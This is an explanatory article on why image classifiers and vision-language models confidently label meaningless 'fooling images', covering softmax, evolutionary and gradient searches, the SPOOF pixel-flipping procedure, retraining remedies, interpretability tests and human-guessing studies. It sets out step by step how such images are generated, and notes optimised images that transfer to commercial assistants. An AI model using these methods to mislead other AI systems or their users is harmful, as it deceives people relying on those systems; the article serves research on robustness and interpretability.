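# Why neural networks recognise objects in meaningless images, and whether people can understand the reason

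## Meaningless images, confident labels, and what an explanation would be

An image classifier is a neural network that scores an image against each label on a fixed list. Classifiers work well on photographs, but they also give very confident labels to some pictures in which people see nothing. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) reported what has become the standard example, in which a network labelled white-noise static, like the picture on an untuned television, as a lion with near certainty. The network gave its label for every example at the start of the paper a confidence of 99.6% or more.

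A search program had made the static by altering the pixels over and over, keeping the changes that raised the network's score for a label. The network was AlexNet, which had learned from 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. *SPOOF* (Gupta, Adami and Dolson, 2025) reports that similar searches have since fooled newer designs. Researchers call a generated image a fooling image if people recognise nothing in it but a network labels it with high confidence. It is difficult to find out what in the static led to the label "lion", and to explain it in a form that a person can understand.

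### From pixels to a confidence

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. AlexNet takes a colour picture of 227 by 227 pixels, with three numbers per pixel, or 154,587 in total. These pass through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products in many different combinations, and applies a simple extra step (in AlexNet, mostly replacing negative sums with zero). The results, called activations, go to the next layer. Each operation is simple arithmetic, but the network has millions of weights.

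The last layer produces one raw score for each label, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then turns the whole set of logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for label $i$, and the sum runs over every label on the list. The probability $p_i$ is the network's confidence in that label.

Suppose the logit for "lion" is 12 and the other 999 logits are all 0. Then $e^{12}$ is about 162,755, each of the others contributes $e^0 = 1$, and the confidence in "lion" is 162,755 divided by 163,754, or about 99.4%. Because the formula is exponential, a modest change in a logit can change the confidence a lot. With "lion" at 7, the confidence would be only 52%, and at 10 it would be about 96%.

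Two properties of this formula matter for fooling images. The first is that the probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, so adding 50 to every logit leaves them unchanged. A confidence of 99.4% therefore means that the logit for "lion" was much higher than the others. It does not show whether the picture contains much that looks like a lion.

The other is that the probabilities of the listed labels always add up to one. There is no "none of these" option unless the designers add it as an extra label. Without that label, the output can show that nothing on the list fits only by spreading the probability out. The network could do this for static by giving all 1,000 labels equal logits, which would make each probability 0.1%, so the formula does not force it to be confident.

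In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) ran a test that partly shows how much of the problem comes from softmax itself. They fed 10,000 samples of random noise to a network that classifies handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever any digit received a probability above 50%. With a softmax output, the error rate was 98.35%. When they replaced softmax with a separate yes-or-no probability for each digit, so that all ten could be near zero at once, the error rate fell to 68%, and the average confidence on the remaining errors was still 87.9%. The lack of a "none of these" option therefore accounts for some of the false alarms on noise in that small network, but most remained without softmax. These must come from the logits, and so from the weights.

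### Training as opposed to programming

Nobody chose those weights one by one. A programmer decides each step of a conventional program and can usually say what a given line is for. To train a network, people choose an architecture (the number, size and type of the layers), a set of labelled images, and an objective (a formula for how bad the network's errors are). For classifiers, the objective is usually the negative logarithm of the confidence in the correct label, which is about 6.9 when that confidence is 0.1% and 0.006 when it is 99.4%.

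A procedure called gradient descent then adjusts the weights, which begin as random numbers. For a batch of training images, the computer works out how a slight change in each weight would alter the objective, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this with another batch, many thousands of times. The finished network uses whatever method lowered the error. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

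A recent experiment illustrates the contrast with programming. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI language model, to write the weights of small networks directly, without training or tools. This worked well for the video game Breakout. Astra worked out a rule (predict where the ball will land and move the paddle there) and translated it into weights. Two language models could then translate the weights back into an ordinary program, which chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tried. The approach worked much less well for handwritten digits, where Astra's networks averaged about 50% accuracy. A network of the same architecture reached 96.7% after ordinary training, and even a crude method that compares each picture with the average image of each digit got 82%.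 These were only three attempts by one model, which had no access to the images, so they don't prove that a good digit recogniser is impossible to write by hand. But they fit the usual reason for training networks, which is that nobody knows how to write down the rules for recognising things.

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network able to learn to recognise objects, and that after training anyone can inspect every weight and compute every activation. Yet they could not explain how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond describing its arithmetic.

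One possible explanation of why the network labels the static image "lion" is the full computation that produces the label. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats a written-out computation as a valid explanation but usually a poor one. Such an explanation is accurate and causal, but it is far too long to be illuminating, and it handles every input separately, so working through one piece of static teaches a reader nothing about the next.

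Lillicrap and Kording argue that neural networks are hard to understand because they are hard to compress. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. As of 2019, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet (the photograph collection that AlexNet learned from) below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and even the compressed networks were not readable. On this view, the visual world is full of arbitrary detail, and a network has to store much of that detail to handle it. If so, there may be no short account of everything a classifier does, but there could still be a short account of one behaviour, such as its response to meaningless images.

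### Fooling images and adversarial perturbations

Adversarial perturbations are related to fooling images and are better known. They are small changes to an image that alter a network's label while people go on seeing the same object. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took photographs that AlexNet had classified correctly and searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a different label of their choosing. The changes were nearly invisible, and in one set of examples every altered photograph was labelled "ostrich".

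In both cases an optimiser exploits the network's scores. The search for an adversarial perturbation has to stay very close to a real photograph, while the search for a fooling image can range over all possible images and doesn't need a photograph to start from.

The mistakes also differ. When a network labels a perturbed photograph of a dog "ostrich", it has missed a correct label that was on its list. Static has no correct label, so the mistake is the network's high confidence, and "lion" at 0.1% would have been acceptable. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that fooling images have no coherent label and so do not fit into ordinary training, where every example needs one.

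The difference also affects the remedies. Adversarial training trains a network on deliberately perturbed images with their correct labels, to make it harder to fool. Goodfellow and colleagues generated new perturbations as the weights changed, and cut a digit classifier's error rate on such images from 89.4% to 17.9%. The technique requires a correct label for each image, so there is no strong reason to expect the benefit to extend to meaningless images, which have none.

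Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested a case between the two. Borji changed real photographs so heavily that they became coloured noise. The results look like fooling images, but the network still gives them the photograph's original label. Adversarial training did not make these images any harder to produce. Resistance to small perturbations therefore seems to be separate from resistance to this kind of failure, at least for the networks in that study.

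Researchers have studied altered photographs far more than meaningless images. Gupta and colleagues describe the behaviour of modern networks on deliberately unrecognisable images as largely unexplored. A finding about altered photographs may well apply to static, but researchers would need to show that it does.

### Three questions and three tests

The question "Why did the network label this a lion?" can mean several things. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, distinguishes asking why a model made a particular decision from asking how it solves a whole class of problems. A slightly different division is helpful for fooling images.

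1. What in the image drives the label?
2. How do the network's parts turn that into the label?
3. Why did training produce those parts?

One of the patterned images from Nguyen and colleagues, which a network labelled a baseball, has red stitching on a white background. A plausible answer about the image is that the stitching causes the label. An answer about the parts would trace how the pixels of the stitching raise some activations in the early layers, and how these raise the logit for "baseball". An answer about training might be that red stitches on white are common in photographs of baseballs and rare elsewhere, so weights that respond to them lowered the error. A person can have one of these answers without the others, for example by finding that covering the stitches lowers the score without knowing which neurons are involved. The static has no stitching to point to, so even the question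 about the image is hard to answer.

An explanation needs to be more than plausible, because people are good at finding themes. Szegedy and colleagues collected the real images that most strongly activated a single unit of a network, and the images in each group seemed to have something in common. When they did the same for random mixtures of units, the groups seemed just as meaningful. A reader who saw only one of those groups could have given a convincing explanation of a mixture picked at random.

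A human-interpretable explanation should therefore pass three tests.

First, an explanation should let a person predict new cases. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this directly by giving people the explanation, asking them to predict the network's behaviour on inputs they have not seen, and comparing their accuracy with that of people who did not get the explanation. For fooling images, a person who knows why the network labels one piece of static a "lion" should be able to sort new pieces of static into those that will get the label and those that won't. The complete list of the network's weights fails this test because a person can't use it to predict any case, even though a computer can use it to predict every one.

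The second is that interventions confirm it. If an explanation credits some part of the network, removing that part should destroy the behaviour (the part is necessary), and keeping it while neutralising everything else should preserve the behaviour (it is sufficient). The same applies to parts of an image. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) gives a clear example, though it concerns a small language model whose designers had forced most of its weights to zero. The model had to close a piece of quoted text in computer code with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found a handful of connections that record the opening mark and copy it to the end. The model could still do the task with only these connections, and it failed when they were deleted.

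The third test of an explanation is whether a person can use it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge explanations by whether they lead to concrete decisions and interventions outside interpretability research. Someone who understood why the network labels some static "lion" should be able to draw a new example by hand, without an optimiser, or repair the network so that it stops responding to static but still recognises lions. Sharkey and colleagues list making a deceptive input by hand among the ways to validate an explanation.

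None of the tests gives a simple yes or no. Barez and colleagues admit that any pass mark is somewhat arbitrary, that studies with human participants are expensive, and that an explanation clear to a specialist may be unclear to everyone else.

An explanation can also succeed at a general level and fail at a specific one. It may be much easier to explain why fooling images exist at all than why a network labels one particular image a "robin". Similarly, physicists explain the pressure of a gas without following any single molecule. Lillicrap and Kording discuss this analogy but are wary of it, because gas molecules are interchangeable and the parts of a brain may each be different. Their worry seems to apply to trained networks too.

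The noise experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues show the gap between the two levels. They argued that networks built from mostly linear parts tend to give extreme outputs far from the training data, which would explain why noise gets confident labels. When they gave 1,000 samples of noise to a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, it confidently mislabelled 93.4% of them, much as the argument suggests. But it labelled about half of those as frogs and none as ships, horses or aeroplanes, which the general argument does not predict.

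## How the images are made and which networks they fool

Goodfellow and colleagues fed random noise to their networks and recorded whatever label came out. Getting a particular label, such as "lion", usually takes a search guided by the network's confidence in that label. The person running the search doesn't need to know anything about lions or how the network works.

Nguyen and colleagues searched for images in three ways: evolving raw pixels, evolving a small program that draws patterns, and following the gradient of the network's confidence. Their main target was a version of AlexNet whose top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs. They also used LeNet, a much smaller network that classifies handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. LeNet was trained on MNIST, a standard collection of 60,000 greyscale images of digits, each 28 by 28 pixels.

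### Evolving raw pixels

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores them, and makes slightly altered copies of the ones that score well. Here the candidates are images and the score is the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which works on all the labels at once. For each label it stores a champion, meaning the image with the highest confidence for that label so far. It then repeats four steps:

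1. Pick one of the stored images at random and copy it.
2. Change the copy at random.
3. Run the network on the copy and read the confidence for every label.
4. Store the copy as the new champion for any label on which it beats the old one.

An altered copy of the best "lion" image can therefore become the best "tennis ball" image if the network gives it a high confidence score for "tennis ball".

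In the raw-pixel version, each image is a list of numbers, one per pixel for the grey digits and three per pixel for colour pictures. The numbers start as random values, so the first images look like static. Whenever the program alters an image, each number has a 10% chance of changing, and this chance halves every 1,000 generations.

LeNet was very easy to fool this way. In fewer than 50 generations, every run found images for all ten digits that LeNet classified with at least 99.99% confidence, even though they look nothing like digits. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99%.

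Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the digit network was easy to fool because its training set was small, since a network can pick up accidental details more easily from 60,000 digits than from 1.3 million photographs. AlexNet, trained on the photographs, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence across the 1,000 labels was only 21.59%. The search reached 99% for 45 labels, including the one for the well-known "lion" static.

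### Evolving patterns

The second encoding uses a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small network, separate from the classifier, that draws the image. It takes a pixel's horizontal and vertical position, $x$ and $y$, and outputs its colour. Running it once for every position produces the whole image. Evolution alters the CPPN's connections, weights and functions instead of changing pixels directly.

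The functions make the pictures regular. If a CPPN sets the brightness of a pixel to $e^{-x^2}$, with $x = 0$ at the centre of the image, the left half mirrors the right because $x$ and $-x$ give the same brightness (0.78 at both $-0.5$ and $0.5$, for example). A sine function of $y$ rises and falls repeatedly, which produces horizontal stripes. CPPNs begin with almost no structure and gain parts over the generations, so the search produces simple patterns before complicated ones.

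Nguyen and colleagues had hoped that a search guided by AlexNet would produce recognisable pictures, because CPPNs can draw things that both people and AlexNet recognise. On a website called PicBreeder, visitors had evolved CPPN images by choosing the ones they liked, and had named the objects they saw in them. AlexNet's top label for these images was often related to the name that people had given them.

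Most of the images that the CPPN search found were unrecognisable. On LeNet, the median confidence again reached 99.99% by 200 generations. On AlexNet, it reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, a quarter as many as the raw-pixel search used. *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports that, on 50,000 real test photographs, AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% for those it labelled correctly and 33.7% for those it got wrong. A typical CPPN image therefore scores about as high as a photograph that AlexNet labels correctly, and a user who saw only the confidence could not tell them apart.

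Dogs and cats were an exception, with noticeably lower confidences. Nguyen and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that ImageNet has very many dog and cat pictures, so AlexNet may have learned these animals more thoroughly. The second is softmax. An image that raises the logit for "Japanese spaniel" will probably raise the logit for "Blenheim spaniel" too, and if two logits are equal, neither label can get more than 50%. If the softmax explanation is right, AlexNet may classify meaningless patterns as dogs just as readily, but split its confidence among breeds. The experiment didn't distinguish between the two explanations.

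### Parts without a whole

The CPPN pictures often share features with the objects they are labelled as. Across 50 separate runs, images that LeNet labels "1" tend to contain vertical bars, and those it labels "2" tend to have a horizontal bar in the lower half. The image AlexNet labels "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the one it labels "remote control" has a grid of buttons. The search only has to find something that separates one of AlexNet's labels from the other 999, so it gets no reward for producing the rest of the object.

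More than one pattern can usually lead a network to give the same label. Within a single run, the images for three kinds of lizard looked alike, as did those for three kinds of small fluffy dog, but another run produced a different type of image for the same lizards.

Many of the pictures repeat one motif. This could simply be because CPPNs tend to produce repeating patterns whatever the goal. To check, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and ran AlexNet again. Its confidence fell slightly for many of the images, so the extra copies had been contributing to it.

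They took this as a sign that such networks learn small and medium-sized parts of objects more than their overall structure. A real remote control has a limited number of buttons, so a network that had learned its overall shape should become less confident as the rows of buttons multiply, but AlexNet became more confident.

The evidence for this is suggestive but weak. The effect was small, although a small fall in confidence near 100% can correspond to a large fall in the logit, so the logits would have been a better measure. The test shows that repeated parts count in favour of a label, but a network could add a little to the score for every extra button and still use the overall structure.

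### Following the gradient

Evolution needs only the network's outputs. Anyone who also has the weights can use a faster method, which is training turned around. Gradient ascent leaves the weights fixed and adjusts the *pixels*, moving each one a small step in the direction that raises the confidence, then repeats:

$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \nabla_x \, p_c(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $p_c(x)$ is the confidence in the chosen label $c$, the gradient $\nabla_x$ gives the effect of changing each pixel, and $\eta$ sets the step size.

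Nguyen and colleagues started from the average of the ImageNet pictures plus very faint noise and stopped when AlexNet's confidence reached 99.99%. The results were again mostly unrecognisable, but they looked different from both the static and the CPPN patterns. Different starting noise produced different final images for the same label.

The researchers could make the images more recognisable by adding constraints. In one version, they shrank the image towards the average by 1% at every step, and the mean confidence over 20 labels was 98.6%. In others, they also blurred the image slightly at each step. With the strongest blurring, confidence never reached 99% for many labels, but some of the pictures became clearer. Blur and shrinkage reflect the researchers' own assumptions about what pictures look like, and searching for high confidence alone didn't lead towards anything a person would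 recognise. Interpretability researchers later built on constrained gradient ascent to study what networks have learned.

### Do the images fool other networks?

If an image fools only the network that guided the search, the cause is probably a chance feature of that network's weights. If it also fools other networks, the networks must share something that explains this, such as their training photographs.

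Nguyen and colleagues trained two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 CPPN images on each, and tested each set on the other network. The two networks gave the same top label to 64.4% of the images, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 labels. But both networks had at least 99% confidence in that label for only 6.1% of the images. When they agreed, the network that had guided the search was more confident 96.6% of the time.

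Agreement was lower between networks of different designs. GoogLeNet learned from the same photographs as AlexNet, but it is deeper and makes fewer errors. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved on GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's top label for 17.3% of those evolved on AlexNet.

These numbers suggest that something both networks learned makes a label such as "starfish" the best available one for a CPPN image, and that something specific to one set of weights raises the confidence from moderate to extreme. An explanation that mentions only orange shapes on blue might account for the label but not for the 99% confidence.

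All of these networks learned from the same photographs, so what they have in common could as easily reflect a quirk of that collection as a fact about starfish. Nguyen and colleagues tested only CPPN images on a second network. They did not report whether a second network also labels the "lion" static a lion, and the static's effect could well depend more on one network's particular weights.

A search can find images that fool several networks at once if it selects for them. A further run scored each image by the average confidence of three networks: AlexNet, its close relative CaffeNet, and GoogLeNet. After 4,000 generations, the average was at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 labels. An average that high is possible only if each network is at least 70% confident.

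### Adding a label for fooling images

AlexNet had no "none of these" label, so an obvious remedy is to add one. Nguyen and colleagues took CPPN images that had fooled a network, added them to the training set under a new label, trained another network on the enlarged set, and repeated the search on the new network.

Training on fooling images didn't protect networks that read handwritten digits. The researchers repeated the cycle of finding fooling images and training a new network on them until they had 15 networks, and by the end almost a quarter of the training images were fooling images. The later networks read real digits about as well as the first, but the search kept finding new images that fooled them. The fifteenth network's median confidence in these images was 99.15%. Median confidence was lower for two networks in the middle of the series, at 72.5% and 76.1%, but it rose again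 in later networks.

With AlexNet, by contrast, one round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images, about seven times as many as for an ordinary label, reduced the median confidence that the search could reach from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. The large number of fooling images seems to have been necessary, since retraining without overrepresenting them did not prevent fooling.

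Nguyen and colleagues suspected that CPPN pictures are easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits, which are also just strokes on a plain background. They tested what the retrained AlexNet had learned by giving it 70 *recognisable* PicBreeder images, of a kind it had never seen. It put 45 of them in the fooling class. So it had learned to detect the style of CPPN drawings, which is useful for filtering out one generator's images, but it had not learned to detect whether a picture is meaningless.

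### A simpler search on newer networks

Gupta, Adami and Dolson repeated these experiments in 2025. Their AlexNet results were close to the originals, with medians of 90.81% for CPPN images and 25.89% for raw pixels. They then tried two later designs, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ResNet-50, like AlexNet, is a convolutional network, which slides small pattern detectors across the image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts the image into 16-by-16-pixel patches and combines information from all of them.

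Gupta and colleagues also ran longer searches, allowing 50,000 trial images per label for raw pixels, compared with about 8,000 in Nguyen and colleagues' search. AlexNet's median confidence rose from 25.89% to 99.91%. AlexNet had seemed fairly resistant to static only because the first search stopped too early.

Their own method, SPOOF, is simpler still. It has no population and no pattern generator:

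1. Start with a completely black image.
2. Pick one pixel and one of its three colour values at random.
3. Set that value to a random number.
4. Keep the change if the confidence in the chosen label rises, and undo it otherwise.
5. Repeat 50,000 times.

For each search, the table shows the median confidence over the 1,000 labels. The last row shows the proportion of pixels that SPOOF changed.

| Search | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
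|---|---|---|---|
| CPPN, original length | 90.81% | 51.62% | 79.48% |
| CPPN, 50,000 trials per label | 99.15% | 81.82% | 92.41% |
| Raw pixels, original length | 25.89% | 28.67% | 95.08% |
| Raw pixels, 50,000 trials per label | 99.91% | 79.51% | 99.49% |
| SPOOF, 50,000 trials per label | 96.85% | 98.02% | 99.61% |
| *Pixels changed by SPOOF* | *2.35%* | *1.25%* | *3.62%* |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/16 is the easiest of the three networks to fool, which is clearly right for scattered pixels but wrong for CPPN patterns. With the original raw-pixel search, the transformer was already 95% confident, while both convolutional networks were below 30%. SPOOF needed only about 13,700 trials per label to reach a median confidence of 95% on the transformer. For CPPN patterns, AlexNet's confidence was higher than the transformer's at both search lengths.

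ResNet-50 was the hardest network to fool with CPPN patterns and with a long search over raw pixels, yet SPOOF reached 98% on it by changing 1.25% of the pixels, or roughly 630 dots on a black background. The starting image seems to matter a lot. SPOOF worked best from black, took a little longer from white, and did worst from random noise, where ResNet-50 was the most resistant of the three networks.

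There were also some failures that the medians don't show. The *mean* confidence under SPOOF was 75.42% for AlexNet and 79.53% for ResNet-50, far below their medians, so the search must have got stuck on a sizeable minority of labels. On ViT-B/16 the mean was 99.41%, and SPOOF succeeded for every label.

The SPOOF images are harder to explain than the CPPN patterns. The CPPN "remote control" has buttons, so one could argue that AlexNet responds to parts of objects. That explanation doesn't fit the SPOOF images, because a few hundred coloured dots on black contain nothing that looks like part of an object.

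Gupta and colleagues also retrained the networks with an extra class for fooling images, and concluded that this offers little protection. After retraining, SPOOF still reached median confidences of 97.24% on AlexNet, 99.72% on ResNet-50 and 99.99% on ViT-B/16. Raw-pixel evolution still worked on AlexNet and ViT-B/16, but on ResNet-50 its median confidence fell from 79.51% to 2.60%. For CPPN images on AlexNet, the median fell only from 90.81% to 83.97%, which seems to contradict the drop to 11.7% that Nguyen and colleagues found.

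The two retraining results probably don't contradict each other. Nguyen and colleagues retrained the whole network, which took about ten days, while Gupta and colleagues retrained only the last layer. The last layer can only reweigh the activations that reach it, so if the earlier layers respond to a CPPN pattern much as they respond to a photograph, it has little basis for telling them apart, even with a new label. Gupta and colleagues also gave SPOOF 150,000 trials per label on the retrained networks, three times as many as before. The high confidences therefore prove that fooling images still exist after this kind of retraining, but they don't rule out that it made a difference, and the search did take longer.

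### Models that match pictures with text

All the networks so far choose from a fixed list. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has no list. One part of it turns an image $x$ into a vector $g(x)$, another turns a caption $c$ into a vector $f(c)$, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(x, c) = \frac{g(x) \cdot f(c)}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert f(c) \rVert}$$

A score near 0 means the image and caption are unrelated. The maximum is 1, but even a well-matched pair scores only about 0.3.

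Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints*, looked for single images that fool CLIP on many captions at once. They started from random pixels and used gradient steps to raise the lowest caption score at each step. Their captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings. The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 with their own titles, while one unrecognisable image scored at least 0.54 with all ten, so CLIP would have ranked it above the real *Mona Lisa* in a search for that painting.

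Freiberger and colleagues also included the caption "random noise image", which gives CLIP something close to a "none of these" option. Ordinary noise scored 0.28 with that caption and no more than 0.18 with any painting. The fooling image scored only 0.24 with the caption, less than half its score for each painting. The added caption was therefore enough for CLIP to handle random noise, but not the optimised image.

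The effect extended beyond paintings. The researchers optimised another image for 25 ImageNet labels, and it outscored 99.92% of the real test photographs with those labels. They also fooled BLIP and SigLIP, two newer models of the same general type, but for those they altered existing pictures instead of starting from noise.

Freiberger and colleagues also found a partial remedy. In CLIP, image vectors and caption vectors sit in separate regions, and the researchers shifted the two groups towards each other. The old fooling image then outscored only 3.2% of the real photographs. But when they ran the search again on the shifted model, the new image outscored 63.2%. Like retraining, the shift worked much better against old fooling images than against new ones.

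### Assistants that can answer "this is noise"

Current AI assistants accept images and reply in ordinary language, so they can answer that a picture shows static, whereas AlexNet had to choose one of its fixed labels. It is unclear whether this stops meaningless images from fooling them. Optimised meaningless images have been tested on fixed-label classifiers and CLIP-type models, but there seems to be no published test on a current assistant. The closest experiments used either optimised images with real content or empty images that had not been optimised.

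Optimised images with real content can mislead assistants. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) used public CLIP models to make subtle changes to pictures, which then misled commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. *GHOST* (2025) describes images generated to make a model report an object that they are meant not to contain. Images optimised on the open model Qwen2.5-VL had this effect on GPT-4o 66.5% of the time. An image optimised against one model can therefore mislead an assistant that the attacker has no access to, at least when the image has real content.

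Results on empty images vary a lot between models. Chen, Soydaner and Saunders (2026), in *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing*, gave small open models patches of a single flat colour and asked them to choose between a human, animal, cartoon or alien face and "none of the above". Qwen2-VL answered "human" for every patch, while LLaVA-1.5 never did. When the researchers asked Qwen2-VL to describe 20 of the patches freely, it described a person in all 20.

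The wording of the question mattered as much as the model. When Chen and colleagues listed the category names without describing them as kinds of face, Qwen2-VL stopped answering "human" for the patches, while LLaVA-1.5 began answering "human" for 12% of them. The flat-coloured patches had not changed, so much of the answer must have come from the question. Wording cannot mislead AlexNet in this way, because it receives only pixels.

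In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other models about pictures that they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. If an assistant confidently described an object in static, that would therefore be weak evidence that the static had caused the description. A proper test would ask the same question about the static, ordinary noise, a blank image and a missing image, and compare the answers.

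Training can change this behaviour, with a limitation similar to the retrained AlexNet's. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, found that 74% of the time, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about an all-black image as if the content were there. They then trained it to answer on correct images and decline on blank and mismatched ones, and the rate fell to 0.4%. However, the model also declined more often on valid images, 14.8% of the time, up from 2.6%. When they trained it with only correct and blank images, it learned to decline only on blanks. It still answered 92% of the time when the picture was of the right general kind but didn't show what the question asked about.

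## Whether people can see what the network responds to

The simplest explanation for a confident label would be that the image contains something a person can point to, such as the red stitching on the "baseball". Nguyen and colleagues described images like theirs as totally unrecognisable to human eyes, but had not tested them on people. Psychologists have since shown such images to more than a thousand volunteers and asked them to guess the network's labels. The two main teams disagree about the results, partly because one way of counting the guesses gives nearly 90% and another about 10% for the same data.

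### Guessing the network's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) told participants about a machine that names the objects in pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. Participants had to "think like a machine" and guess its answer for each image. About 200 people took part in each experiment. Four of the experiments used the same 48 CPPN patterns, all of which had fooled AlexNet.

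In the easiest version, people saw a pattern with two labels, AlexNet's own and one taken at random from the labels of the other 47 patterns. They chose AlexNet's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement was above chance for 45 of the 48 patterns.

A random label can be easy to reject. If the choice for a round golden blob is between "bagel" and "pinwheel", the colour is enough to decide. Zhou and Firestone therefore repeated the test with AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, such as "pretzel" for the blob. People agreed with the network less often, but still more often than chance for 71% of the patterns. Zhou and Firestone concluded that people could pick up deeper features than colour.

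They then showed all 48 labels at once. For 63% of the patterns, AlexNet's label was among the five that people chose most often, compared with 10.4% by chance. The results hardly changed when the question was simply "What is this?", with no mention of the machine.

Zhou and Firestone's last test on meaningless images used eight pieces of static that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved pixel by pixel. People saw all eight together, next to a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the static that fitted the label best. They matched each image to its label more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. Zhou and Firestone say that each image seems to contain a small "object" on very close inspection, often near the centre, so the static may not be as empty as it looks.

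People also did better on the later static trials than on the earlier ones, which Zhou and Firestone took as a sign that practice helps. The improvement could also have come from elimination, because all eight images stayed on the screen throughout and anyone who had matched a few correctly had fewer left to choose from.

Three further experiments used altered digits, photographs and 3D objects. People did better than chance on those too, but the altered pictures have real content, so these results provide little evidence about meaningless images.

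### What the percentages count

For most of the experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who scored above chance. With 48 labels, 88% of people did. It is easy to misread this as people agreeing with AlexNet 88% of the time.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* With 48 patterns and 48 labels, a person who guesses will match AlexNet once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, plus half of those with exactly one. To see what this measure gives when people see nothing at all, Dujmović and colleagues imagined a group of blindfolded participants. The probability that a blindfolded person gets $k$ matches is

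$$P(k) = \binom{48}{k}\left(\frac{1}{48}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{47}{48}\right)^{48-k}$$

This gives a 37.2% chance of exactly one match and a 26.4% chance of two or more. A blindfolded group would therefore score about 45% on this measure (half of 37.2%, plus 26.4%). The measure also treats a person with two matches the same as a person with 48. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched AlexNet on even half of the patterns.

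Dujmović and colleagues preferred the mean agreement, which is the percentage of images on which an average person gives the network's label. The table shows their figures for the meaningless images. The last column is a simple correction for guessing. If a person knows the network's label for a share $s$ of the images and guesses evenly among $n$ options for the rest, the expected agreement is $a = s + (1-s)/n$, which rearranges to

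$$s = \frac{a - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

| Task | Mean agreement | Chance | Share known, if the rest were guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% | 48% |
| Patterns, network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% | 23% |
| Patterns, 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Patterns, 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% | 8% |
| Static, eight images | 29.0% | 12.5% | 19% |

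The first four rows all use the same patterns, but the last column falls from 48% to 8% across them. If people had recognised a bagel in the golden blob, they would have chosen "bagel" whatever the alternatives were, and the column would have stayed roughly constant. People therefore seem to use the patterns mostly to rule labels out, which works well against one random label and poorly against 47. Some of the fall could also come from people not reading all 48 labels before answering.

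How often people agreed with AlexNet also varied a lot between patterns. The one AlexNet labels "chainlink fence" looks like a chainlink fence, and most people chose that label. The "computer keyboard" pattern has rows of rectangles, and agreement was moderate. Dujmović and colleagues counted 21 of the 48 patterns with agreement at or below chance. For about three quarters of the patterns, people most often chose a different label from AlexNet's.

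### Harder alternatives and different images

If people rule labels out by colour and rough shape, they should do badly when every label fits both. Dujmović and colleagues tested this with ten of the patterns. One contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels it "volcano". People had to choose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have a glowing orange curve. Across the ten patterns, people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time, just above the 25% expected by chance. A separate group, who saw the same patterns with random alternatives, chose the network's label 49.8% of the time.

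The network had all of these labels on its list of 1,000 and still gave its choice more than 99% confidence. An orange curve can explain why "volcano" is a better label than "penguin", but not why the network chose it over "table lamp".

The researchers chose the alternatives by eye, which is a weakness because they were picking labels that look right to people. The experiment therefore shows that people can't single out the network's label from other plausible ones, but not how well they would do if they could consider all 1,000 labels.

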